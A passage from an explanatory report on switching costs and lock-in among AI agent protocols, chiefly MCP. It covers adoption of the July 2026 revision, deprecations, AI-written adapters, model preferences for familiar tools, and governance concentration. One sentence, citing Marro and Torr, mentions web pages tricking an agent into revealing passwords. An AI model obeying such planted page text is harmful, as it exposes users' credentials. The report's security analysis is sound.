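This made the flaw much easier to remove than JavaScript's mistake about "null", which many web pages depended on. A protocol can have a large installed base, only a small part of which uses a given feature.

### Earlier changes to how MCP carries messages

MCP's maintainers had already replaced its transport, the method that carries messages between client and server. The first remote transport, HTTP+SSE, used a long-lived connection. By March 2025, a developer building a hosting service had complained in the GitHub discussion *State, and long-lived vs. short-lived connections* that such connections made remote servers hard to scale.

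The March 2025 revision added another transport, Streamable HTTP, but kept the handshake. The maintainers decided against adding WebSocket, a common technology for two-way connections, as an official option. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal, each additional transport would multiply the combinations that clients and servers had to support. Browsers also can't attach login headers to a WebSocket connection.

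Applications were slow to adopt Streamable HTTP. In August 2025, about five months after its introduction, only 95 of 341 MCP clients (28 percent) supported it, according to findings by Guo and colleagues reported in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

The maintainers took 13 months to turn Hefner and Roth's June 2025 proposal to remove the handshake into a released version. Developers disagree about what the change reveals. InfoQ (2026) quotes one who wrote that, with hindsight, "stateful MCP was clearly wrong". The complaints about scaling came after MCP's launch, so they don't show that Anthropic ignored a known alternative in 2024. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the original design looks more like second-degree path dependence, a regrettable choice that was reasonable at the time. Keeping the handshake in March 2025 is harder to excuse,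 because developers were reporting the problem by then.

### Deprecations and the twelve-month minimum

The July revision also deprecated several features. They still work, but new software should not adopt them. The dates come from Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026).

| Feature | Purpose | Replacement | Earliest removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | Lets a server find out which folders to work in | Name the folders in a tool's inputs or the server's settings | First revision on or after 28 July 2027 |
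| Sampling | Lets a server use the application's language model | Connect the server directly to a model provider | First revision on or after 28 July 2027 |
| Logging | Sends a server's log messages to the client | Use ordinary logs or monitoring software | First revision on or after 28 July 2027 |
| Dynamic Client Registration | Registers a client with a login service | Publish a document that identifies the client | First revision on or after 28 July 2027 |
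| HTTP+SSE | Carries messages over a long-lived connection | Use Streamable HTTP | Three months after the deprecation policy became final |

The official sources conflict on the last row. The release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) gives HTTP+SSE a year before removal instead of three months. Either period is a minimum, and the maintainers may keep a feature for longer.

Before this revision, the maintainers had no consistent rule for removing features. In March 2025 they added batching, which let a client send several requests in one message, and they removed it in the next revision, that June, without a deprecation period. Under MCP's new policy, a feature must normally stay deprecated for at least twelve months before removal. The maintainers may shorten the period to 90 days if the feature poses an active security risk that they can't fix otherwise.

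The policy is a compromise between stability and the work of supporting old software. At a meeting in March 2026, large companies that build on MCP called indefinite support for past versions "corrosive tech debt". The maintainers were also reluctant to promise more than a year because the field was changing quickly.

Sessions and the handshake did not get a twelve-month notice period. Alexander's proposal called for the new version to omit sessions while unmodified servers kept using an older one. The specification sets no date for retiring older versions, so a server's owner can postpone updating it indefinitely.

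The policy also does not specify how long the developer kits must support each version. Suppose a kit supports only the latest version, and the maintainers remove a feature in July 2027. A developer who updated the kit in June 2026 and next updates it in August 2027 would lose the feature without seeing a warning.

### Support for both versions

A client or server can support both the old and new versions. The table shows which combinations work, based on Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026).

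| | Old-only server | Server with both | New-only server |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old-only client** | Works | Works | Fails |
| **Client with both** | Works | Works | Works |
| **New-only client** | Fails | Works | Works |

A client that supports both versions can try the new one first and fall back to the old handshake if that fails. A client that supports only the old version can't discover the new one. Because only one side needs to support both, companies can upgrade at different times without losing connections to their partners. The first company to upgrade therefore avoids most of the loss that causes excess inertia in Farrell and Saloner's theory.

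Hefner and Roth considered making the handshake optional within the new version, but rejected the idea because every implementation would have had to maintain two ways of working. During the transition, the official developer kits maintain both instead. The kits for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# supported the new version on the day of its release, after a ten-week trial. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, most server developers don't have to change anything to stay connected. Inside Java (2026), a site run by Oracle's Java team, advises Java developers to adopt the new version without disrupting existing users.

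This support makes the transition safer but less urgent. It can also keep the old protocol in use between two upgraded programs. According to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, a client built with the TypeScript kit still opens with the old handshake unless its developer changes a setting. A server built with the kit's new software answers both versions by default, so the client and server will use the old one. The Ruby kit instead chooses a version automatically, as Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Versions* explains.

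According to the TypeScript kit's documentation, caution makes sense with command-line tools because some old local servers never answer an unfamiliar opening message. A client that tries the new version first has to wait for a timeout before it can connect to one of these servers.

### A thousand servers, one month apart

The largest companies adopted the new version quickly. GitHub had updated its server before the official release, and Sam Morrow, who runs it, told Arcade that the work was mostly deleting code and that it had brought "nothing but wins". Cloudflare supported the new version on the first day. Three days after the release, the Agentic AI Foundation wrote that "the ecosystem adopted it almost immediately".

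Wang and colleagues tested that impression on a random sample. On 24 October 2026, the official MCP registry contained 49,562 records, of which 31,326 listed a suitable remote server. The researchers drew 1,000 of these and contacted each one that day and again on 24 November. They sent one request from the new version, "server/discover", and one from the old version, "initialize". They did not log in or run any tools.

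| Response | 24 October | 24 November |
|---|---|---|
| Old protocol only | 499 | 400 |
| Both protocols | 98 | 123 |
| New protocol only | 29 | 26 |
| Login required | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Other | 42 | 57 |

In October, 499 of the 626 entries whose supported protocol could be determined, or 80 percent, supported only the old one. In November, it was 400 of 549, or 73 percent. Many entries belong to the same operators, so they do not all represent independent decisions. Grouping entries by domain to account for this puts the November share between 59 and 82 percent.

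Much of the fall in old-only servers came from servers whose protocol support could no longer be determined. Of the 499 old-only servers in October, 395 were still old-only a month later, 27 had added the new protocol, and 77 could no longer be classified. Sixty-two of those 77 were unreachable, including 46 on a single host whose secure connections were failing. Five other entries were newly identified as old-only, bringing the November total to 400.

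The cleanest comparison uses the 422 entries that showed only the old protocol in October and still showed a protocol in November. Of these, 27 (6.4 percent) added the new protocol, and none dropped the old one. Sixteen of the 27 were under one domain, so a single operator's update may explain most of the change. Without that domain, the figure is 11 of 406, or 2.7 percent.

Some of these changes may not have happened during the month. In October, 17 of the 27 entries, including all 16 under the one domain, had required a login when they received the new type of request, so they might already have supported the new protocol behind the login. When Wang and colleagues excluded all entries that had blocked the October request this way, they found 10 additions among 386 entries, or 2.6 percent.

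If 2.6 percent of old-only servers added the new protocol every month, half of them would have it after about 26 months. At 6.4 percent a month, it would take about ten and a half months. Two observations are too few to establish a steady rate, and one large host could change the rate suddenly. The researchers plan a third round of observations for about 24 December.

### What the server counts leave out

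Servers that require a login are the largest gap in the evidence. The old-only share in November would be 49 percent (400 of 824) if all 275 of these servers supported the new protocol, and 82 percent (675 of 824) if none did. The true figure could be lower than 73 percent, because companies that maintain a login system may be more likely to update their servers, but nobody has measured this.

The sample also gives each entry the same weight, however many calls it handles, but use may be highly concentrated. In AgentMarketIndex's figures, ten listings accounted for 65 percent of measured installs. If remote calls were equally concentrated and the ten busiest servers had updated, most calls could already go to servers that support the new protocol, even though most servers had not changed. The Foundation's account of fast adoption by large providers is therefore compatible with the slow change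 in the registry sample.

However, the researchers tested what servers could answer, not which version applications chose, so their results measure support rather than use. On the day of the release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support across Claude products as still rolling out. The TypeScript kit's default could also leave many updated servers receiving old-style requests.

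About four weeks after the revision, an earlier measurement by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli found that 3 of 188 servers that revealed a protocol (1.6 percent) supported the new one, according to Wang and colleagues. Their November round found 27 percent. The comparison gives only a rough sense of the trend, because Sunkavalli chose the sample differently and used an additional check to exclude servers that answered any request at all.

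The registry had also changed between the two studies. Of the 991 entries whose history Wang and colleagues could retrieve, 581 had first appeared after Sunkavalli's measurement. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from new servers built with updated kits rather than from changes to old servers. Similarly, Symbian lost its lead among smartphone buyers to newcomers while its own sales were still growing.

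The old protocol has several versions. In November, 523 entries completed the old handshake, and 185 of them replied with a version older than 2025-11-25, although that version was a year old by then. Seventeen replied with the first version, from November 2024. Many servers lag behind even when an update keeps the handshake, which suggests that neglect explains part of the delay.

### A new specification and an old installed base

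MCP's maintainers changed a basic part of a dominant protocol less than two years after its launch, and download counts show no sign that this drove developers away. Monthly downloads of the main development kits were close to half a billion when the change was released and exceeded 700 million by late November, though the later total may include one more programming language. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the claim that design flaws become permanent once a protocol becomes dominant.

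Most observable servers still had not adopted the change after four months. That is a short time for such a change, since IPv6 was only about halfway through its transition after three decades. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of 51 Python applications, which found that all but two still worked with the old version of the language about eight years after an incompatible new version came out. The owners of those applications maintained them, while some projects in the MCP registry may have no active maintainer.

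A firm date might speed up the change, but probably not in time to prevent breakage. Wang and colleagues cite research on applications that use hosted language models, which found that most observed migrations from retired models came after the retirement date, even though requests to those models began to fail. If MCP applications stopped supporting the old handshake, many server owners might respond only after users complained.

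The slow migration isn't yet evidence of excess inertia. A server that runs on one machine and never uses sessions gains little from an update, so its owner may be right to wait. The extra work falls mainly on the makers of applications and developer kits, who have to maintain and test the old handshake for as long as they want to reach these servers. Wang and colleagues recommend that applications keep the old handshake so they can still connect. To show that lock-in does harm, a researcher would have to compare this extra work with the work of updating the servers.

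The revision is also weak evidence about whether a rival could replace MCP, because the same maintainers coordinated the whole change and toolmakers could keep their tools, the tool descriptions and usually their developer kit. A rival would not control MCP's official kits, and it would have to either persuade toolmakers to adopt a new protocol or supply adapters for the old one. MCP's ability to fix its flaws may even make replacement less likely, because a rival that fixes the same flaws would have less to offer.

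In the release-candidate announcement, the maintainers wrote of breaking changes, "We don't intend for that to be the norm." They expect to add future features as optional extensions, which developers can adopt without rewriting the core of their software. This should make later revisions easier, but it also means the July 2026 break may be a poor guide to how readily the maintainers would make another.

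### A flaw the maintainers declined to change

In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported a flaw in how MCP starts local servers. An application starts one by running a command on the user's computer. If an attacker can change that command, perhaps through a settings page that accepts text from outside, the application may run the attacker's program instead. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the company's researchers ran commands on six live platforms this way.

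OX Security proposed that the official kits accept only approved commands, or only commands from a declared list. According to OX, Anthropic declined to change the protocol, saying that the design was a secure default and that developers were responsible for checking their inputs. Tom's Hardware also reported that Anthropic called the behaviour "expected".

OX Security has a commercial interest in drawing attention to security problems, and this part of MCP is meant to start programs. But a safer default in the kits would protect developers who forget to check their inputs, as many evidently do, though a strict list of approved commands could stop some legitimate servers from starting.

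The reported reason for the refusal was a disagreement about who should provide the protection, not concern about breaking existing servers, so the refusal is not clear evidence of lock-in. Lock-in would be a better explanation if the maintainers had accepted that the design was wrong but kept it for compatibility. Such cases would be hard to find in the official record, because the Model Context Protocol's index of proposals lists only those the maintainers have accepted or completed.

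## Does AI make it cheaper to switch protocols?

To switch in the historical cases, typists had to retrain, web authors had to rewrite pages, and engineers had to write adapters by hand. Language models can now read the documentation for an unfamiliar interface, write an adapter for it and translate old code. Switching agent protocols may therefore be easier than switching was in those cases, at least where most of the work is writing code.

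### Adapters on demand

Marro and Torr (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that AI agents will make it cheap to connect almost any two digital services. Suppose one calendar program records a meeting as a start time and a length, while another needs start and end times. Without AI, a programmer would have to read both sets of documentation, write and test the conversion, and update it whenever either program changed. A model can read the documentation and write the conversion code in minutes, and the code then runs without the model.

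If a service has no interface for other software, an agent can use its website as a person would. On WebArena, a test of how well agents complete tasks on realistic websites, the best score rose from 8.87 percent in March 2023 to 71.6 percent in January 2026, compared with 78.24 percent for people.

A dominant company often has reason to block a good adapter, as Nintendo did with Atari's. Marro and Torr think agents will largely remove its power to do so, because newcomers could use them to connect to a dominant service without its help. Companies can still resist through terms of service, many of which forbid automated access, or with tools such as Cloudflare's, which leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages of nonsense. These obstacles matter less for MCP and A2A, whose specifications are open. Marro and Torr recommend that agent software include adapters between the two protocols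 and any later ones.

### Agents that negotiate their own formats

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa et al., 2024) proposes Agora, a protocol that lets agents agree on a format when they need one. In one demonstration, an agent that manages bookings for guided tours of London asks another agent for weather forecasts. At first they write to each other in ordinary sentences, and both sides pay for a language model to process the messages.

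The agents then negotiate a format in which each request contains a location and a date, and each reply contains a temperature in Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four weather conditions. They record the format in a protocol document, a plain-text description that other agents can download. Each agent writes a short program to handle its side, so later requests don't need a language model to pass the data. If a program fails, the agents can go back to exchanging sentences.

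Negotiating the format and writing the programs cost $0.043. An average exchange in sentences cost $0.020, so the new format paid for itself by the third request. In a larger test with 100 agents and 1,000 queries, the total cost was $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with sentences alone.

These figures don't show that Agora is cheaper than MCP, which already uses structured messages. Agents also need a common standard to use Agora, because both sides have to follow its rules for identifying and exchanging protocol documents. That standard is much smaller than MCP, but it also has a network effect.

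The agents in the larger test shared their documents and came to use the same ones for the same tasks. An early document could therefore spread in the way Arthur described, even if a better one was possible. But if two agents can negotiate a replacement for only a few cents, they could stop using the common document whenever it suited them both.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

The best-documented example of cheap migration is the rewrite of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines of its code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. At the peak, about 64 copies of the model worked at once, some writing code and others checking it for faults.

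The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. At $250,000 per engineer, that would have cost $750,000. By these estimates, AI reduced the cost by 78 percent, not counting Sumner's own time, and the duration by 97 percent. Sumner writes that until very recently, the choice of language was "a one-way decision" for a project like Bun.

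Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a version of Claude that the company had not yet released. Bun also had an unusually thorough set of tests, with about a million checks on each main operating system. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the old and new code. Many MCP servers probably don't have comparable tests.

Even with these tests, 19 known faults got through. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, a Zig command that checks a result runs in every build, but the similar Rust command is left out of the version that users receive. One such command also performed a necessary update, so the update stopped happening in that version.

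Bun's rewrite differs from a protocol switch mainly because Bun kept its interface. People who had written programs for Bun did not have to change them, and Sumner's team did not have to coordinate with anyone else. Bun is therefore good evidence that rewriting software has become much cheaper, but not that a whole market can now easily change its interface.

### Why a thin wrapper is cheap to replace

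Many MCP servers contain little that would need rewriting to switch protocols. In *From REST to MCP*, Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025) studied 116 official servers and could classify 114 of them. In 101 of those (88.6 percent), some or all of the tools relied on a REST interface that the vendor already offered. All of the tools did in 87 servers, and 80 of these were thin wrappers, whose tools did little more than pass requests to the existing interface.

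GitHub's server, for example, has a tool called "search_repositories". It accepts a search term, a sorting method and an order, as GitHub's REST interface does, and passes them to GitHub's existing systems, which do the search. To offer the tool through another protocol, a developer would write a new description and new code for receiving and returning messages, but would not change the search code. The key the server uses to access the vendor's system could often stay the same too.

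Software can already do much of this work. Mastouri and colleagues wrote a program that generates MCP servers from OpenAPI descriptions, and 76 percent of the 2,190 tools they tested worked. After the program repaired errors in the descriptions, such as wrong web addresses and missing login requirements, 94.2 percent worked. A similar generator could quickly give a rival protocol a supply of tools, comparable to the apps that Windows Phone lacked, although somebody would still have to find and fix the ones that didn't work.

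The 88.6 percent figure probably overstates how common wrappers are. Mastouri and colleagues considered only vendors with a public REST interface, which owned 165 of the 279 working repositories in the official catalogue. If 88.6 percent of those 165 were wrappers and none of the others were, wrappers would make up 52 percent of all 279. Private servers that connect to a company's own databases may also be harder to replace.

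Most MCP projects use the protocol for some other purpose, rather than studying, extending or securing it. Chidambaram and colleagues put 93.7 percent of their 33,319 GitHub projects in this category. The owners of such projects have little attachment to MCP, but they may not want to spend a weekend replacing it either.

### Models favour what they have seen

AI could also strengthen an established protocol. Models learn from public code and text, which contain two years of MCP examples but none for a newly released protocol. Studies of programming languages, code libraries and tools suggest how large this advantage might be.

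In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five models 3,011 programming exercises in each of nine languages. They counted how often the first answer passed the exercise site's automatic tests. The table shows the results for the best model, DeepSeek-V3, beside a rough measure of each language's popularity.

| Language | GitHub projects with over 100 stars | Exercises solved at first attempt |
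|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 79.8% |
| Go | 45,000 | 76.8% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71.2% |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24.3% |
| Racket | 450 | 20.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 did almost as well in Rust as in Python, even though Rust had only about a fifth as many popular projects. A technology may need enough examples for a model to learn from, but not as many as the market leader has. The threshold depends on the model. Qwen3-Turbo, a weaker one, solved 37 percent of the exercises in Python but only 2 percent in Rust. Gu and colleagues also had AI tools build whole applications. Those built with mainstream technology typically needed one or two rounds of correction, while those built with niche technology often needed five to ten.

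Models also choose familiar technology when nobody tells them what to use. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to start each of five software projects 100 times. Speed was important in all five projects, but the models chose Python, a relatively slow language, in 58 percent of cases and never chose Rust.

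Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) directly tested how models choose tools in *BiasBusters*. They gave seven models ten groups of five interchangeable tools, with 100 requests per group, and rotated the order so that each tool came first once. An unbiased model would have used each tool 20 percent of the time. Depending on the model, 25 to 37 percent of choices would have had to go to a different tool to make the split even. A model that gave one tool 55 percent of the requests and divided the rest equally among the other four would fall within this range.

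Extra training on text about one tool strengthened a model's preference for it, which supports the concern that models will favor established protocols. But the best predictor of whether a model chose a tool was how closely the tool's description matched the request, and a newcomer can rewrite its description in an afternoon. Blankenstein and colleagues also greatly reduced the bias by having software pick at random among the relevant tools.

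None of these studies compared protocols, and most of the models they tested are now well behind the best. Users can also override the models' default preferences. Sumner asked for Rust and got it, and a developer can likewise name a new protocol and include its specification in the model's input. The bias is more likely to matter when people let an agent choose the technology, which may become more common.

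### Adapters that fail quietly

An adapter has to be very reliable to be useful for long tasks. If it translates 99 percent of calls correctly and a task needs 50 calls, the task succeeds only 61 percent of the time, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. At 99.9 percent, it succeeds 95 percent of the time. Some errors will be hard to notice, as when an adapter passes on a price in dollars as a price in euros.

Marro and Torr acknowledge that models can silently corrupt data by inventing matches between fields or leaving out important ones. They also warn that attackers can use web pages to trick an agent into revealing passwords. An adapter that relies on an agent to operate a website would be exposed to such attacks. Code that a model writes once and a person reviews would be safer.

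Cheap adapters may also be harder to maintain as a group. If 1,000 firms each have a model write a private adapter between the same two protocols, a change in either protocol may break all 1,000, and each firm has to find the faults in its own adapter. With a shared adapter, one repair works for every firm that uses it. Marro and Torr therefore want developers to publish reference versions of common adapters. They consider the risks manageable but warn that users could become dependent on the companies that supply the agents.

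### Small changes, late migrations

Developers are often late to make even small code changes, which suggests that code is not the main obstacle to switching. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied applications that had to switch to another language model before a fixed date because OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was shutting down the older one. Kim searched GitHub for code changes that made this switch and estimated that 82 percent came after the shutdown.

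The median change added 14 lines of code, and 43 percent of the changes listed an AI assistant as co-author, so the amount of programming is unlikely to explain the delay. Some of the late changes did no harm because the application no longer used the old model. Among late changes that two reviewers confirmed as real migrations, 40 percent repaired an application that had stopped working. The sample leaves out projects that never switched, so it may understate the problem.

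The length of notice made a large difference. Anthropic gave 62 days' notice for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 97 percent of the observed changes were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants interface, and only 14 percent were late, although developers had to rewrite code instead of just changing a model's name. Kim notes that the need for a rewrite may have encouraged planning. Projects that already had a layer for switching between models were late about as often as the rest, although only 115 projects had one.

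About 8 percent of the confirmed migrations involved failures that the software had hidden. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time because it replaced the error message with that fixed reply.

Only 8 percent of the migrations were to another company's model. A forced upgrade of MCP might similarly lead most users to its next version, even if AI made a rival protocol just as easy to adopt. Models aren't protocols, but the slow uptake of MCP's July revision also suggests that many owners don't act until something breaks.

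### Which costs fall

The table breaks down the $10,000 switching cost from the earlier example of a firm considering a better protocol. The amounts are invented to show how the parts combine.

| Part of the switch | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting connectors | $5,000 | $500 |
| Testing | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Security review and permissions | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Contracts and coordination with partners | $1,000 | $1,000 |
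| Checking and maintaining AI-written adapters | – | $700 |
| **Total** | **$10,000** | **$5,200** |

With AI, rewriting becomes 90 percent cheaper, but the total cost of switching falls by only 48 percent, from $10,000 to $5,200. AI can draft the answers to a bank's security questionnaire, but someone at the bank still has to accept responsibility for them. The lower total can still change the decision. In the earlier example, a better protocol that would last only two years saved the firm about $6,900, which is too little to justify spending $10,000 but enough to justify spending $5,200.

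Cheaper code helps a firm much less when its partners all use the old protocol. In the earlier example of a user with 100 partners, cutting the cost of adoption from 5 to 0.5 only reduces the loss from switching alone from 75 to 70.5. A good adapter would turn that loss into a gain, so AI weakens this kind of lock-in mainly if it produces reliable adapters.

AI should reduce the total cost of switching most for thin wrappers with good tests and few security requirements, and least for hospital equipment and banking systems, where approval may cost more than programming. AI probably makes lock-in to MCP weaker than the older cases suggest, but nobody has measured the full cost of moving a working agent system from one protocol to another.

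### An experiment with free code

A field experiment could show how much of the remaining delay is due to coding work. Researchers would select 360 MCP servers that have active owners and support only the old version of the protocol. For half, they would use AI to write and test an update, then send it to the owner ready to accept. They would leave the other half alone as a control group. If 6 percent of the control group updated within a month, close to the highest estimate from the registry sample, 180 servers in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 15 percent. Little or no difference between the groups would suggest that coding work is not the main cause of the delay.

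The researchers could then offer a different set of firms a finished adapter to a rival protocol and record the hours each firm spent on programming, security review and negotiations with partners. They would also send the same harmless test requests through both protocols for six months and compare the answers to find errors that produce no warning. If programming took only a small share of the hours, better coding models could do little more to reduce the cost of switching.

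## Can an open protocol still leave users dependent on a few companies?

AI can rewrite a connector with little effort, but it can't give a developer access to what another company controls. A company may control the text of a standard, the main software that implements it, or complements such as registries, hosting, identity systems and stored user data. Android's core code was open, for example, yet Google kept phone makers dependent through its app store and contracts. MCP and A2A could likewise be open and still leave users dependent on a few companies.

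### What membership of the foundation buys

The Agentic AI Foundation sells several levels of membership. The table gives the fees for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation, as listed in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*.

| Level | Fee | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A seat on the Governing Board and a say in budget, strategy and new projects |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate someone for a shared board seat |
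| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | May join working groups and nominate people for committees |
| Associate (nonprofits, universities, governments) | Free | May take part, but without a vote |

Only eight companies can be Platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation, and all eight places are taken. The foundation had 305 members on 22 October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), so Platinum members made up less than 3 percent of the total. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) describes a Technical Committee that reviews proposals for new projects and has one seat for each Platinum member. Developers who wanted the foundation to host a rival to MCP would therefore need the approval of companies that have built on MCP.

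The day after the launch, a contributor to a W3C mailing list wrote that the foundation looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025) replied in *Agentic AI Foundation* that W3C and the Eclipse Foundation also charge fees, mostly to pay their staff. The new foundation's fees don't buy votes on the text of MCP, which individual maintainers decide.

### Who decides on the text

Under Model Context Protocol's governance rules, core maintainers vote on changes to the specification. Lead maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint or remove core maintainers. No company has a reserved seat, but all eight people in these roles work for large companies. The table combines the current list of maintainers with the employers named in Model Context Protocol (2026), Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update*, Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) and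 Nalley.

| Employer | Lead maintainers | Other core maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | David Soria Parra, Den Delimarsky | Peter Alexander, Paul Carleton |
| Amazon Web Services | – | Clare Liguori |
| Google | – | Kurtis Van Gent |
| Microsoft | – | Caitie McCaffrey |
| OpenAI | – | Nick Cooper |

Anthropic's employees can't change the governance rules alone. An amendment needs the votes of six of the eight core maintainers (two-thirds, counting the leads), and Anthropic employs four. It also needs the approval of LF Projects, the Linux Foundation entity that holds MCP. But only a lead maintainer can propose an amendment, so the four core maintainers from other companies can't start a vote to abolish the veto. Under an MCP succession proposal, if one lead leaves, the other appoints the replacement.

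Candidates for maintainer of Model Context Protocol must have shown that they can put the protocol's interests above their employer's. The licence is probably a stronger safeguard. It lets anyone copy the specification and develop it separately, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI own enough popular applications to make a separate version worth supporting. That threat should discourage Anthropic's maintainers from using the veto to help their employer on an important question. It is less effective on small questions, because nobody would split the protocol over them.

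Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced this structure in July 2025, more than four months before the foundation existed, so the move to the foundation did not create it. In April 2026, Soria Parra said at the maintainers' roundtable that "little has actually changed" in the project's governance.

Under the rules Agent2Agent (A2A) had in March 2026, before it joined the foundation, eight companies, by contrast, each appointed one employee to a steering committee: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Each member had one vote, so Google needed four other members' votes to win a vote of the full committee. The rules also called for the committee to choose a new way of selecting its members 18 months after the project began.

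Foundation ownership prevents a company from withdrawing either protocol, charging for it or moving it to a closed licence. The Agentic AI Foundation also argues that foundation ownership frees developers from one vendor's product decisions. This argument is more convincing for A2A than for MCP, where two employees of one vendor have the final say. Neither protocol's foundation can tell its members how to treat competitors' tools inside their own products.

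### Features that start in one company's product

A company can also gain influence by improving its own software faster than the standard changes. The Social Science Research Council's AI Disclosures Project gives two examples from late 2025. Anthropic added tool search and examples of tool use to its own developer kit, rather than to MCP, a few days before it donated the protocol. OpenAI released the Apps SDK, a kit for showing other companies' services inside ChatGPT. The kit worked with ordinary MCP servers but set new, poorly documented requirements for the application displaying the services, so competitors could not easily display the same apps.

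OpenAI and Anthropic then worked on a shared version with the developers of the open project MCP-UI. They released it in January 2026 as MCP Apps, the first official extension to MCP. It lets a tool return a form, chart or dashboard that the user can operate inside the conversation. Nalley reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Visual Studio Code and the open-source agent goose all support it, so a toolmaker can now build one interface for all four.

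### What GitHub stars can't show

Even if no company controls the protocol, most users may depend on the same few servers. *MCP in Practice* (Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) counted the GitHub stars of 2,874 servers from the directory PulseMCP. The top ten servers had 45.7 percent of the stars, and the top 10 percent had 88.3 percent.

Stars are a weak measure of use. Rosenblat and colleagues acknowledge that stars don't measure downloads. A star also counts the same whether the person who gave it uses the server every day or never. It applies to a whole project, which may do much more than run an MCP server, and private servers have no public stars. Installs are closer to use, and in AgentMarketIndex's figures they were even more concentrated, with 65 percent going to ten listings.

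Concentrated use also doesn't always make users dependent. Of the ten servers with the most stars, only three (GitHub, Context7 and Framelink) relied on a single cloud service with no local alternative. The server for Blender, a 3D design program, runs entirely on the user's computer, so people can keep using it even if its developer abandons it. MindsDB's server connects to several competing databases, so users can switch between them more easily. GitHub, however, could restrict the service its server relies on, no matter who maintains the MCP code.

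### Hosts, logins and registry names

Users of remote servers may depend on the companies that host them. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to contact 179 servers and reached 76, of which 65 were on Cloudflare's network. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares. The index is 1 when one company has the whole market and 0.1 when ten companies have equal shares. It was 0.736 for these servers, and Sohail treats anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated.

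This result is weak evidence about MCP as a whole. Of the 76 servers, 56 came from Smithery, a company that lists and hosts MCP servers, and they all shared one web domain. If all 56 were on Cloudflare's network, only 9 of the other 20 were, and the index for those 20 would be 0.275, just above the threshold. Sohail also dates the data to June 2025. By May 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys had identified more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints, according to *Exposed by Design* (2026). Cloudflare also relays traffic for sites that run elsewhere, so a Cloudflare network address doesn't prove that Cloudflare hosts the server.

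Logins may matter more. Smithery runs the login system for the servers it hosts, and 53 of its 56 reachable servers required a login, compared with 10 of the other 20. A toolmaker who leaves such a platform has to set up another login system, and users have to grant access again. The logins also kept Sohail's security scanner from inspecting most of the tools, so an outsider would need an account to check them.

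Server owners can evidently change hosts. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 370 (4.2 percent) had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same registry name. The ability to move makes it harder for a host to lock in toolmakers, but it is risky for users because MCP does not notify an installed client of the change. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

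Of the 8,900 servers, 40.6 percent had silently changed their description or destination at least once, without changing their identifiers. Most of these had rewritten their descriptions, which may be harmless. The more serious gap is that the registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it won't show when a tool that used to draft invoices starts sending them. Kraishan recommends recording the definitions and asking users to consent again when a server moves to another host. That would protect users, but it would also give the registry's operator more power over toolmakers.

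### Who holds the user's context

In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) expect AI companies to compete mainly over context, the information about a user and a task that makes an answer useful. If someone has told an AI assistant about a child's allergies, a preferred writing style and a half-finished house renovation, a new assistant may give worse advice, even with a better model, until the person explains everything again. Better answers also bring in more users, who provide more context, so an early lead can grow much as it does in Arthur's model.

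MCP can weaken this effect. If a person's documents, calendar and code are available through MCP servers, any compatible application can use them, and a small company can compete without making a separate agreement with each service. Moure and colleagues therefore argue that the protocol spreads power. But they point out that Google became dominant in email and browsers even though email and the web use open protocols.

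Users can move their data and context between AI applications only if the companies that hold them allow it, and those companies may prefer not to. A service has to make its data available before an MCP server can pass it on. According to Moure and colleagues, Atlassian, Notion and Slack's owner, Salesforce, were restricting access for Glean, a company that searches business data, while launching products that competed with it. AI applications also hold their own context. In August 2025, developers outside OpenAI could not retrieve a user's ChatGPT memories through an API, even with the user's consent.

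MCP could also carry these memories. An assistant could act as a server and offer them to other applications, or the user could keep them on a separate memory server that every assistant reads and updates. Such servers existed in 2025, but no standard specified what they should offer or how users should give consent.

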